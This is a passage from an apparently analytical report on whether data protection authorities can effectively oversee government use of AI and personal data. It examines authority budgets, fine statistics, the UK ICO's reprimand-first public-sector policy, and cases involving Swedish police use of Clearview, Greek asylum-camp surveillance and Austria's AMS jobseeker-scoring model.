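Data protection authorities often blame weak enforcement on a lack of money. If they are right, oversight of state AI may depend as much on the authority's budget as on its statute, and a government can avoid scrutiny by underfunding the authority. Competition authorities with more staff do get better ratings. But a regulator may also do little because it is cautious or badly organised, which a bigger budget would not necessarily change.

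### Who pays

Pozzo di Borgo (2021), in *Report on the Funding of Data Protection Authorities*, gathered replies from 54 ministries and national authorities for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Nearly all the authorities get most of their funding from the state, though the way they receive it varies.

| Source of the budget | Examples in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Its own line in the state budget | Most national authorities |
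| A line within a ministry's or prime minister's budget | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain |
| Parliament's budget | Belgium, Cabo Verde, Germany, Hungary, Portugal |
| The presidency's budget | Brazil, Senegal, Tunisia (temporarily) |
| Fees from organisations that handle personal data | United Kingdom |

The British fee rises with an organisation's size, and 738,769 organisations were registered to pay it in March 2020. The regulator doesn't have to ask a minister for this money each year, but it must chase late payers. In 2018–19 it sent 3,335 notices threatening fines for non-payment.

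Some data protection authorities get their budgets through a body they may need to investigate. A ministry that builds the state's computer systems, for example, has little reason to want more staff inspecting them. Uruguay's authority gets its money through the government's digital agency. In Mauritius, the ministry for information technology directly controlled spending on the authority's staff.

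Even budgetary autonomy doesn't guarantee a stable budget. Mexico's data protection authority, INAI, had legal control over its own budget, but it was among the authorities whose funding fell between 2018 and 2020, several years before Mexico abolished it.

Authorities in other middle-income countries described shortages too. Senegal's could not cover training and computer equipment. Serbia's wanted 23 more staff and 70 million dinars, while Albania's asked for 11 people and received nine. Authorities in richer countries had similar complaints. Latvia's asked for 15 new posts and got five, and Croatia's still thought it had too little after its resources grew by 35% in 2019 and 17% in 2020.

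The authorities had between 17 and a little over 200 employees. The smallest would struggle to audit one complicated welfare system while carrying out its other legal duties.

### Seventy interviews

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published a study in 2024 of how these shortages affect authorities' work. It conducted 70 interviews across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. In most authorities, it interviewed the head, an official who worked with other authorities, and one who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions.

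Most authorities received more money when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The European Commission's 2020 review found that their combined staff had grown by 42% and budget by 49%. But their work also grew, and 20 authorities still considered their funding insufficient in 2023. Interviewees in only six countries thought their authority had enough staff.

Handling complaints took up much of the extra money. The GDPR requires authorities to deal with every complaint, including trivial ones, so many authorities put complaints first and investigate on their own initiative with whatever time is left. At one authority, complaints rose by 80% in two years.

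Suppose an authority has 100 staff, and 80 of them handle complaints. If complaints rise by 30%, it needs 104 people to handle them at the same pace. If the government increases the total to 120, the authority has 20% more staff but only 16 people free for other work, down from 20.

Relying on complaints is a particular problem for oversight of state AI. "People can't complain about that because they don't know at all," one interviewee said of digital systems in general. The parents whom Sweden's fraud model flagged were in this position. An authority that only answers complaints would probably have missed the model for as long as the journalists did.

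Many authorities also struggle to hire staff with the right technical and data protection knowledge, a problem interviewees reported in at least eight countries. Some authorities must recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists, and specialists often leave for better-paid private jobs once trained. Lithuania's authority told Pozzo di Borgo that ten extra posts would cost €190,000, or €19,000 each, which is a low budget for hiring a software auditor.

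An authority without such people has to rely on what the organisation under investigation tells it. Money can therefore be decisive for inspections even if it doesn't make the authority's leaders bolder.

A few interviewees described a more political risk. In most member states, the authority sends its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry, which may be able to cut the total. In one country, that ministry also ran large national databases of sensitive personal data. If the authority fails to investigate the ministry, outsiders may suspect it is protecting its budget.

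FRA did not document a ministry punishing an authority in this way. One interviewee raised the possibility that a ministry might refuse to let the authority's director travel after an unfavourable decision. Most interviewees thought their authorities acted independently, but officials are unlikely to notice every case that they or their colleagues avoided.

The study relies on what staff said, and the agency did not check their statements. Authorities also have an interest in saying they need more money. At two authorities, legal officers said a lack of resources stopped them from starting certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient.

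A 2021 audit by Lithuania's justice ministry gives the complaints some outside support. It concluded that the authority would need twice as many staff to do everything the law required. Denmark's authority, on the other hand, became much faster by reorganising its work. It took two to four years to process a case in 2015 but less than one by 2022, after staff had mapped their procedures and removed unnecessary steps. This gave them more time for advice and other preventive work.

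### What 18 authorities planned and did

Interviews can show what staff find difficult, but they can't show whether better-funded authorities behave differently. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* compares 17 national authorities and Hamburg's. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions about its enforcement policy. The questions were based on 16 earlier interviews with current and former staff and other experts.

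Four questions measured how widely an authority supervises, including whether it starts its own investigations and whether it can extend them beyond the original complaint. The other four measured how coercive it is, including whether it warns companies before fining them and whether it publishes their names.

| Supervision | Coercion | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Medium to high | Belgium, Estonia, Hungary, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
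| Wide | Low | Cyprus, Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland, United Kingdom |
| Medium | High | Austria, Iceland |
| Did not fit a group | | Bulgaria, France, Hamburg, Sweden |

About half of the authorities had a tough policy on both counts (the study gives 55% in one place and 45% in another). Their actions in 2019 and 2020 were often milder. Of the 15 authorities with usable data, nine investigated about a third of their complaints or fewer, and 11 imposed fines in fewer than half of the cases where they took formal action.

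To explain these differences, the study uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small samples. The researcher scores each authority from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to a set, such as "authorities with many technical experts". An authority with fewer than two experts is outside that set, one with six is at the midpoint, and one with more than 12 is inside. The researcher then looks for combinations of conditions that consistently accompany an outcome. The method can find different combinations that lead to the same outcome, but it can't estimate how many more investigations an extra expert would produce.

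Wide supervision was associated with two combinations of expertise and perceived resources. The authorities in France, Poland and the UK had many technical experts and said their resources were sufficient. Those in Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia had few experts and said they lacked resources, but they chose equally wide supervision. According to the study, this second group then investigated and fined much less than its stated policy implied. This suggests that a lack of resources limits what authorities do more than what they intend to do.

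The evidence for this is weak, partly because it relies on authorities' own judgments of their resources. Pozzo di Borgo surveyed them at about the same time, and two gave the opposite answer. The Czech authority said it had enough resources, and the Polish one said it did not. The Polish authority is one of only three well-resourced authorities in the first combination, so reclassifying it would leave two.

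Slovakia also fits the second group poorly, because in the study's own figures it is among the three authorities that both investigated and fined most readily.

A more direct test compares the number of staff per complaint with the share of complaints investigated. The correlation is only 0.17, but with 15 authorities the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so staffing might make no difference or a large one. But the Dutch and Romanian authorities, which had by far the heaviest workloads, investigated a small share of their complaints.

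The study also examines whether authorities enforce more when fines fund their budgets. It lists three authorities whose budgets depend on fines: Bulgaria's, Hamburg's and Slovakia's. These three also investigated and fined most readily, which looks like a strong incentive effect. Bulgaria's had a fairly narrow and lenient policy, but investigated 74% of its complaints and imposed fines in 77% of the cases where it took formal action.

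But it isn't clear that these three authorities keep their fines. Pozzo di Borgo lists Hungary and Portugal, but none of the three, as countries where the authority receives money from fines, and places Slovakia's budget under the finance ministry. Portugal's authority is entitled to 40% of the fines it imposes. In 2025 it issued two fines totalling €47,500, so its share would have been €19,000.

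Even if the incentive works when an authority regulates companies, it makes less sense for a body that oversees the state. A fine on a ministry only moves public money from one account to another, and a finance ministry could respond by cutting the authority's grant.

### Fines per country and per employee

If money were the main cause of enforcement, authorities with more staff should generally issue more fines. In 2024 Germany's authorities issued 416 fines, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while about a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. The table compares the 2024 figures from Andersen's *Kary UODO w UE* (2025) with the 2025 figures from EDPB (2026), the annual report of the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

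| Country | Fines in 2024 | Total value | Fines in 2025 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 38 | €85,200 | 542 | €468,953 |
| Germany | 416 | €13.8 million | 499 | €48.1 million |
| Italy | 140 | €145.3 million | 190 | €15.0 million |
| Hungary | 26 | €853,788 | 65 | €255,000 |
| Poland | 25 | €3.1 million | 32 | €15.3 million |
| Portugal | 23 | €138,375 | 2 | €47,500 |
| Sweden | 6 | €5.3 million | 3 | €23,350 |

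Slovakia's authority issued 14 times as many fines in 2025 as in 2024, and its staff can't have grown nearly that fast. The average fine fell from about €2,240 to €865, so the authority probably began processing many minor cases. Italy's authority issued a third more fines, but their total value fell by 90%. We can't tell from either the number or the value of fines whether enforcement got better or worse.

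Staff numbers explain little of the gap in fines between countries. Slovakia's authority is small and Ireland's, which issued four fines in 2025, is one of the bigger ones, yet Slovakia's issued far more fines per employee. Even if Slovakia's had 200 employees and Ireland's only 17, Slovakia's would have issued about 11 times as many per employee, and the real gap is far larger. Germany's high count is the total for 18 authorities, which averaged 28 fines each.

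The authorities' own views of their budgets don't predict fines any better. Five of the authorities that told Pozzo di Borgo they had enough resources appear in the 2025 table of fines, and their median is 5 fines. The median for the 11 that clearly said they had too little is 13. This is a crude test, since the answers are four years older than the fines and the countries differ in size, but it gives no sign that authorities that feel well funded fine more.

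Fines are a poor measure of oversight for other reasons too. Counting fines gives the Irish authority's €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025 the same weight as the Slovak authority's €3,000 fine on a mobile operator over one customer's request for data. It also leaves out orders to stop or change a system, which matter more for state AI than fines do. In October 2025, Austria's authority ended a case about Microsoft software in schools without a fine, but ordered the removal of unnecessary tracking cookies, among other things.

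National law also affects the numbers. Danish courts set the final size of fines. A district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300, and in 2025 a higher court raised the fine to €200,700, the amount the data protection authority had proposed. The EDPB table still gives Denmark's total for the year as €13,300. Germany, which issued the most fines in 2024, exempts its public bodies from them, so its high count is not evidence that it restrains the state.

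Published fines give an even less complete picture, because countries have different rules on publishing them. A widely used database run by the law firm CMS grew by only 159 fines in the year to March 2025, less than half the number that German authorities alone issued in 2024. CMS warns that the true number is much higher than its count. A country can therefore look lenient in such data simply because its authority keeps decisions confidential.

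Few fines can even be a good sign, if organisations obey the law because they expect the authority to catch them. For state AI, the four steps of real oversight are a better test than the number of fines.

### Ireland's budget and its critics

Ireland is the hardest case for the claim that authorities' main problem is a lack of money. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For many of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission makes decisions that affect people throughout Europe.

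The commission's budget grew by €10 million in seven years, one of the larger increases Pozzo di Borgo found. Campaigners still accused it of doing very little. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) calculated in 2021 that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The commission replied in 2022 that it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority since May 2018.

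Both figures can be right, because the ICCL counted major cases that had reached a decision, while the commission counted all complaints it had closed, including those it had settled. FRA notes that Ireland is one of four countries that have each resolved several hundred complaints through friendly settlements. A settlement may give the person who complained everything they asked for without changing how the company treats everyone else. The ICCL's measure is therefore better for judging whether the commission changed how companies behave, although it doesn't account for how long a complicated case should reasonably take.

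Ireland is also typical in fining rarely. The campaign group noyb calculated from the authorities' own statistics that only 1.3% of cases across the EU between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were minor or unfounded complaints that did not warrant a fine, so the low rate does not necessarily show, as noyb claims, that authorities are unwilling to enforce the law.

The commission has since imposed some of the largest fines in Europe. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* lists the TikTok fine and a €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, which is still the record. In 2025 Ireland accounted for four of the roughly 2,160 fines in the EDPB table and 46% of the total value. The criticism that the commission doesn't enforce the law is now out of date, but it is still slow. The TikTok inquiry began in September 2021 and took more than three and a half years.

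More staff might have shortened that inquiry. Larger budgets also came before the larger fines, and complicated investigations can take years, so the early criticism may partly have reflected cases still under way. But other authorities were also putting more pressure on Ireland over the same period, and several of its biggest decisions followed their intervention, so the effects of money and outside pressure are hard to separate.

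One dispute was about willingness more than capacity. In December 2022 the European board told the Irish commission to investigate further how Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used personal data. The commission asked the EU's General Court to annul those instructions, arguing that the board had no power to direct an independent authority's investigations. The court rejected the challenge in January 2025. A staff shortage may have made the extra work less welcome, but a larger budget would not have settled who decides what the commission investigates.

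## Do regulators go easier on public bodies than on companies?

A well-staffed authority may still hesitate to punish a ministry. Fines are the best-known penalty in privacy law, but they probably work less well on public bodies than on companies, for several reasons.

### Why a fine may not deter a public body

Owners pay the fine when a company breaks the law, but taxpayers pay when a public body does. If the fine comes out of the body's budget, the people who rely on its services also suffer. Its managers have no shareholders demanding their removal, so they will often keep their jobs. The regulator can't realistically threaten to close the body either. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro note that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the Navy out of business for polluting.

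Public bodies can also appeal to politicians when regulators rule against them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite laws protecting the environment and endangered species. It lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court, then won an exemption through legislation. Companies lobby for exemptions too, but a public body often already has allies among the politicians who created it.

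In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, an organisation obeys a rule if doing so costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 million, and a company that goes without it faces a 10% chance of a €15 million fine. The company's expected loss is €1.5 million, so it buys the safeguard. If a public agency faces only a 5% chance of the same fine, and a one-in-three chance of getting it overturned, its expected loss is €500,000, so breaking the rule is cheaper. The agency may also find the safeguard harder to pay for, because its managers need political approval for extra money, while a company can often raise its prices as long as its competitors have to comply too.

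The regulator also has reasons to go easy on a public agency. If politicians later overturn a penalty, the regulator has wasted its effort. It may also depend on the agency's services, or its staff may see the agency's managers as fellow public servants. The theory therefore predicts that public bodies will break more rules than companies and receive fewer severe penalties. Unlike the explanation for state-owned telecom operators, this theory doesn't depend on the government making money from the violation.

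### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested both predictions on the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, two US laws that apply to public and private facilities doing much the same work. For air pollution, they studied 3,102 power plants (346 government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (186 government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities (3,797 public) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people.

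They used regression models, rather than matched pairs of public and private facilities, to adjust for differences between states and years, the facility's size, its past violations and earlier action by regulators. They also adjusted for local income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up, because a public hospital may serve a poorer area and have less money for pollution controls. For water utilities, they adjusted for whether the water came from underground, whether the utility bought it, and roughly how old the system was.

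| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water violations affecting health | 14% more | Yes |
| Water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
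| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gaps in air violations are small in absolute terms. Just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke at least one air rule in a given year, so a 9% increase means about one extra violator per 100 facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the gap was no longer significant, perhaps because the facilities were too different to compare.

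The result for monitoring violations is more convincing. A utility may exceed a contamination limit because its river is dirty, but it has much more control over whether it takes samples on time and reports the results.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. Regulators took some punitive measure, even if only a warning notice, about equally often against public and private violators of the air rules, but they were less likely to fine the public ones. Konisky and Teodoro describe the gap for water utilities as 3%, but their model implies that the odds of formal action were about 22% lower for public utilities, so this gap may be as large as the one for air fines. The water gap could also be due to chance (p = 0.18). They still count it as support for their theory because their data cover nearly every recorded violation, but even a complete record can contain chance differences in how regulators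 handled individual cases.

This evidence comes from one country and from environmental law. In a blog post, Konisky and Teodoro suggest that their theory also applies to privacy regulation, but they did not test that. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, including 3,605 of the water utilities, so the study is mainly about federal and state regulators enforcing rules against towns and counties. A national data protection authority may have to act against the same government that sets its budget, which gives it more reason to hold back.

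### Public bodies that respond to enforcement

A later study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson suggests that penalties do change how public bodies behave, so regulators may lose some influence over them by going easy. The Institute for Policy & Social Research summarises the study in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. It used monthly data from 1997 to 2016 on large facilities that discharge wastewater under the Clean Water Act in six US states. Governments owned 1,787 of them, mostly municipal treatment plants, and companies owned 728.

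Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against them, but found no significant response among private facilities. The sample had fewer than half as many private facilities, so the study may have missed an effect on them. Regulators tend to act when violations are unusually high, so some of the improvement at government facilities may have happened anyway. But the same would be true of private facilities, so this doesn't easily explain the difference.

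The study also found mixed evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies. Municipal treatment plants faced enforcement more often than private facilities, while other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, received less attention. The municipal plants exceeded pollution limits more often but were better at reporting. The reporting result is the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found for monitoring by water utilities.

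The two studies are compatible if public bodies break more rules because they expect fewer penalties, but improve once a regulator acts. In that case, leniency is a mistake that leads to more violations. But the wastewater study covers legal and administrative punishments in general, so it doesn't show that fines work better on public bodies than binding orders do.

### Which European states can fine themselves

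Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each country decide whether, and how heavily, its data protection authority can fine public bodies. The UK's authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), compared the rules across the 30 countries made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its *Post-implementation review* (2024) found that 37% of authorities (about 11) impose no fines on public bodies, 33% (about 10) impose reduced fines, and 27% (about eight) treat public bodies like everyone else.

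The laws that Austria, Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg and Spain passed to apply the GDPR exempted most public bodies from fines. France exempted the state itself but not local authorities. Sweden and Poland capped fines on public bodies at 10 million kronor (roughly €900,000) and 100,000 złoty (a little over €20,000) respectively. Regulators can still order an exempt body to change or stop what it is doing, but the body risks less by ignoring the rules until the order arrives.

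Some authorities do fine the state heavily. Portugal's authority fined the national statistics institute €4.3 million over the 2021 census. Among other faults, the institute had not told people that questions about religion and health were voluntary. The institute appealed, and the authority had only 28 employees at the end of 2022, according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), a set of expert assessments of rich countries. Norway's authority fined the country's welfare agency 20 million kroner in 2023 over its handling of sensitive personal data.

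By 2023, authorities in 24 countries had issued 191 fines against public bodies and educational institutions, totalling just over €24 million. These figures, which the ICO takes from the law firm CMS, leave out violations that went unpunished, so they can't show whether authorities go easier on public bodies.

### Britain's preference for reprimands

Parliament allowed the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to fine public bodies, but the Commissioner, John Edwards, chose to do so rarely. In June 2022 he began a two-year trial in which the ICO relied more on advice and public reprimands. The ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) explains that fines can harm the victims of a data breach again by reducing the budgets of services they use.

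During the trial, the ICO issued about 77 reprimands, 54% more than in the previous two years, and 80% of them went to public bodies. It fined public bodies only four times, for a total of £1.2 million. The ICO estimated that these fines could have reached £23.2 million without the policy, so the trial may have cut them by about 95%.

A reprimand is much weaker than an order. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at the law firm AWO, told Computer Weekly that reprimands create no enforceable obligations, so the ICO would effectively have to start a new case if the public body did nothing. A reprimand therefore doesn't count as a binding decision in the test of real oversight, however harshly it is worded.

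The ICO's own economists evaluated the trial and found mixed results. Nearly half of the data protection officers in central government reported new or better procedures. Some said that published reprimands helped them get the attention of senior managers, who worried about their organisation's reputation. About a third of respondents thought the ICO's increased engagement had improved compliance, but just as many saw no improvement.

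Several officers outside central government said the weaker threat of fines made it harder to argue for money and staff. Some public bodies thought the ICO had stopped regulating them. This fits Konisky and Teodoro's theory that a lower expected penalty reduces effort to comply.

The evaluation is weak because it depends heavily on the opinions of people who work for the bodies that avoided the fines. The final survey had only 22 usable responses from central and devolved government. The figures on complaints and data breaches are also inconclusive. Reports of breaches from public bodies rose by 5% in the first year and another 19% in the second. Central government, where the ICO had concentrated its advice, was the only part of the public sector where reports didn't rise in both years. This could mean that the advice worked, but public bodies report their own breaches, so central government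 may just have reported a smaller share of them. The ICO had not expected to see any effect on these figures within two years.

The ICO kept the policy and clarified it in November 2025. Its *Public sector approach* (2025) reserves fines for the "most egregious cases" and lists factors that may make a case egregious, including intent, repeated violations, and actual or potential discrimination from automated decisions. A welfare model that wrongly flagged one group more often than another could therefore lead to a fine.

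In the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), Edwards gives three reasons for keeping the policy: it puts improvement ahead of punishment, protects service budgets, and makes clear what the law requires before public bodies take major decisions. He thinks the ICO can work this way because it has other means of putting pressure on the state, including direct talks with senior officials, parliamentary committees and Parliament. These may well work better than a fine when politicians care about the violation, but they are less promising when the governing party wants the system that breaks the law, since that party usually has a majority in Parliament.

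Recent cases show how the policy works. In October 2026 the ICO gave London's Metropolitan Police a reprimand and a legally binding enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to the Auror platform (Muncaster 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). Two weeks later it reprimanded Staffordshire Police (Muncaster 2026, *ICO Reprimands Staffordshire Police After Domestic Abuse Breach*).

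In November the ICO reprimanded the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how the ministry introduced a new watch-list system, Helios, in October 2024 without a proper way to report and correct mistakes. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. Officers wrongly detained people for extra checks because of inaccurate data. The Home Office set up a temporary reporting system a year later, and the ICO issued the reprimand 13 months after that.

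### Mistrust and exemptions

An authority has to find out what a public body is doing before it can consider a penalty. In FRA's interviews, staff at data protection authorities described public bodies that, out of fear or distrust, started using personal data without consulting the authority. Ministries sometimes drafted laws without asking for the authority's opinion, or gave it very little time to provide one.

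This supports part of the ICO's case for a gentler approach, because a public body that fears a fine may hide a system instead of asking for advice. The ICO says early talks about a £330 million data platform for the National Health Service protected patients' privacy from the start. But an authority that has helped design a system may find it awkward to condemn it later.

Several of FRA's interviewees also had trouble investigating public administrations because of legal exemptions. Article 23 of the GDPR lets countries restrict some of its rules for purposes such as national security, and some national laws give whole institutions a general exemption from certain duties. FRA recommends that governments grant these exemptions sparingly. An exemption can matter more than a ban on fines, because an authority can't order an institution to follow a rule that doesn't apply to it.

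### How experts score 30 countries

For SGI's 2024 edition, experts rated 30 countries from 1 to 10 on whether an independent authority effectively holds government offices to account for how they handle personal data. Sixteen countries scored 9 or 10, meaning they have an independent and effective authority. Nine scored between 6 and 8, meaning their authority has a somewhat limited role. Belgium, Canada, Hungary, the Netherlands and the United States scored 4 or 5, meaning independence and effectiveness are considerably limited.

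The table compares six countries for which SGI describes both how the authority's head gets the job and how many people work there.

| Country | Score | Who chooses the head | Staff | Staff per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal authority only) | 9 | Parliament, on the government's proposal | 301 | 4 |
| Finland | 9 | Government | About 40 | 7 |
| Norway | 9 | Government | 68 | 12 |
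| Estonia | 7 | Government, on the justice minister's proposal | 33 | 24 |
| Slovakia | 6 | Parliament, by secret ballot | 45 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | Royal decree, on the justice minister's recommendation | About 180 | 10 |

Neither appointment rules nor staffing explains these scores. Countries where the government or a minister chooses the head score anywhere from 4 to 9. Estonia has more than three times as many staff per person as Finland but a lower score. Six countries are too few to rule out a connection, but the result fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that who appoints an agency's head is a poor predictor of its other legal protections.

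The power to fine public bodies doesn't explain the scores either. Germany, Austria and Spain exempt most public bodies from fines and score 9, while the Dutch authority can fine them and scores 4.

Appointments can still matter in a particular country. In 2019 Poland's parliament chose Jan Nowak, a former member of the governing party, to head the data protection authority. SGI's experts gave Poland a 6 and criticise him for failing to influence legislation on urgent issues such as AI. In 2023 the opposition-controlled Senate refused him a second term. Hungary's authority, which replaced András Jóri's office, scored 5. It criticised the government over some uses of personal data during the pandemic but, according to SGI, failed to speak out when the governing party misused public data in its election campaigns.

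These scores are expert judgements, and the experts seem to have applied the question differently across countries. The Dutch authority scored low mainly because it lacked staff and rarely imposed large fines, although SGI judged its independence adequate. Ireland lost points over its treatment of technology companies, which has little to do with government offices. Canada's score of 4 mostly reflects gaps in its rules for companies, even though most of its privacy laws cover the public sector.

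High scores are no more reliable. Germany's federal commissioner complained in 2022 that the government had not fully implemented any of the previous year's recommendations, but the country scored 9. Sweden scored 10 while its social insurance agency was still using the fraud model, which the data protection authority had not yet investigated.

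## What happened when data protection authorities challenged AI used by the state?

Individual cases can show what an authority does when a ministry withholds documents or ignores an order, which expert scores like SGI's can't. The cases below come from four rich countries and three that were middle-income at the time. For each case, we check whether the authority learned of the system, inspected it, issued a binding decision and got the public body to obey.

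### An unapproved app in the Swedish police

In February 2020, Swedish media reported that police might be using Clearview AI, a facial recognition app from an American company. An officer uploads a photo, and the app compares the face with a huge collection of pictures the company copied from the open internet. It returns links to possible matches.

The reports prompted Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, to open an inquiry, according to its *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*. It asked the police whether they had used the app and on what legal basis. The police replied that a few employees had used it since autumn 2019 without approval, partly to identify victims of suspected child abuse. In February 2021 IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000). It also gave them until mid-September to train their staff, do what they could to get the data they had uploaded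 deleted and, where secrecy rules allowed, inform the people whose data it was.

The police contested only the fine. They argued that a handful of their 33,000 or so employees had tested a free app, and that no organisation can get everyone to follow the rules every time. Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021), the city's administrative court, rejected the appeal. Swedish law lets police process biometric data only when it is absolutely necessary, and they must be able to show that they follow the law. The police had made no legal assessment beforehand and could say little about how long the app had kept the images. These gaps counted against them, because the court could not conclude that the use was necessary.

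This comes close to real oversight, and it took only a year. The same authority didn't open an inquiry into the Social Insurance Agency's fraud score until 12 years after the score's introduction. Press reports came before both inquiries, so press exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the police leadership had never chosen Clearview. When officers stopped using it in early March 2020, soon after the reports appeared, the organisation lost nothing it had planned or paid for.

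The order to delete the data was harder to carry out, because it bound the police but not the company that held the images. The court noted that nobody had been able to find out what had happened to the images.

Britain's regulator fined Clearview itself £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled that the company's work for foreign police and government agencies put it outside UK data protection law. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025. Two months later Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Acting against a foreign supplier can therefore take much longer than acting against the police force that used its product.

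### Cameras and fingerprints in Greek camps

Greece's migration ministry uses two surveillance systems in its camps for asylum seekers on the Aegean islands. Centaur sends footage from cameras and drones to a control room at the ministry, and its software analyses people's movements and behaviour. Hyperion checks fingerprints and identity cards when people enter or leave.

EDPB's *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine and GDPR compliance order* (2024) reports that the Greek authority learned of Centaur from a government decision at the end of 2021. A committee of the European Parliament, civil society groups and the UN refugee agency then raised questions. *Heavy fine for the Ministry of Migration’s surveillance systems* (2024), from the Greek outlet Solomon, reports that the outlet's journalists had also revealed that the ministry had introduced both systems without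 the required privacy protections.

The ministry made inspection difficult. It gave the authority only some of the documents on Hyperion, citing secrecy, and did not explain Centaur's automated functions. It also changed its legal justification. It first claimed a "legitimate interest" in the data, which the GDPR does not let public bodies rely on when they carry out their official tasks, and then claimed that asylum seekers had consented by signing a form at registration.

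In April 2024 the authority fined the ministry €175,000, its largest penalty against a Greek public body. €100,000 was for incomplete impact assessments, the studies of a system's risks to people's rights that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing starts. The other €75,000 was for withholding information that the authority needed to judge whether the systems were lawful. The authority gave the ministry three months to comply with the law but didn't order it to switch anything off.

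The ministry doesn't seem to have fully complied. Homo Digitalis, a digital rights group that had helped bring the complaint, took part in a follow-up study of the camp on Samos, *Data Rights Violations in the Samos CCAC* (2025). Researchers interviewed 27 people between July 2024 and March 2025. Only five said the authorities had told them anything about the cameras. One recalled signs near the exit, but only in Greek and English.

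The ministry revised its privacy policies, which now rely on the public interest instead of consent. Homo Digitalis found that the new text still doesn't name a specific law that allows the fingerprint checks, and that it contradicts itself on whether Hyperion processes sensitive data. The ministry hasn't published an updated impact assessment, but it has no legal duty to do so.

The interviews are good evidence that the required information didn't reach many residents, although a complainant has an interest in finding that an order failed, and 27 people in one camp are not a representative sample. The interviews can't show whether the ministry corrected its internal documents. Both systems remained in use after the deadline.

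### Austria's ban and its reversal

Austria's public employment service, AMS, began developing a model in 2016 to predict each jobseeker's chances of finding work. The model used details such as age group, sex, nationality group, education, health problems, caring duties and work history to calculate the probability that a person would work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances. AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middle group. Advisers would make the final decision and could consider factors the model didn't include, such as motivation, debt and housing.

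The data protection authority investigated on its own initiative. In August 2020, before the planned nationwide launch, it banned the model starting 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Parliament could have provided that basis by passing a law.

The authority argued that a public body needs specific legal permission to profile people, because a score creates new information about them. It also relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. AMS had told advisers in its guidelines not to accept the scores unquestioningly, but the authority thought advisers with less time for each jobseeker might do so anyway. It did not base the ban on whether the scores were accurate or fair.

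The courts then disagreed for five years:

- In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that existing law already let AMS use the data to assess people's job prospects, and that advisers made the decisions.
- In December 2023 Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court, overturned that judgment. It agreed that the law covered the data. But the EU's Court of Justice had ruled two weeks earlier, in a German credit-scoring case, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the people who receive it rely on it heavily. The lower court had not established how heavily AMS's advisers would rely on theirs.
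- In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, because advisers could override the score using additional information. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

AMS won its case too late to save the model. AMS's head, Johannes Kopf, told the Austrian press that the agency had deleted everything connected with it in autumn 2020, losing development work worth about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes Kopf as saying that AMS won't revive the model, because too much time has passed and a new version would probably use AI instead of the older statistical method. Eurofound's remark that the ruling supports the tool's continued use therefore applies only in principle.

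Austria has the best record of the rich countries on the four steps. Its data protection authority acted early and on its own initiative, and the public body obeyed. SGI's experts cite the ban as a sign that the authority is willing to stand up to the government. But the courts have since sided with AMS, so the independent authority probably made a mistake. The courts' final judgment is hard to check, because AMS never used the model nationwide and nobody could observe how often advisers would have overruled it.

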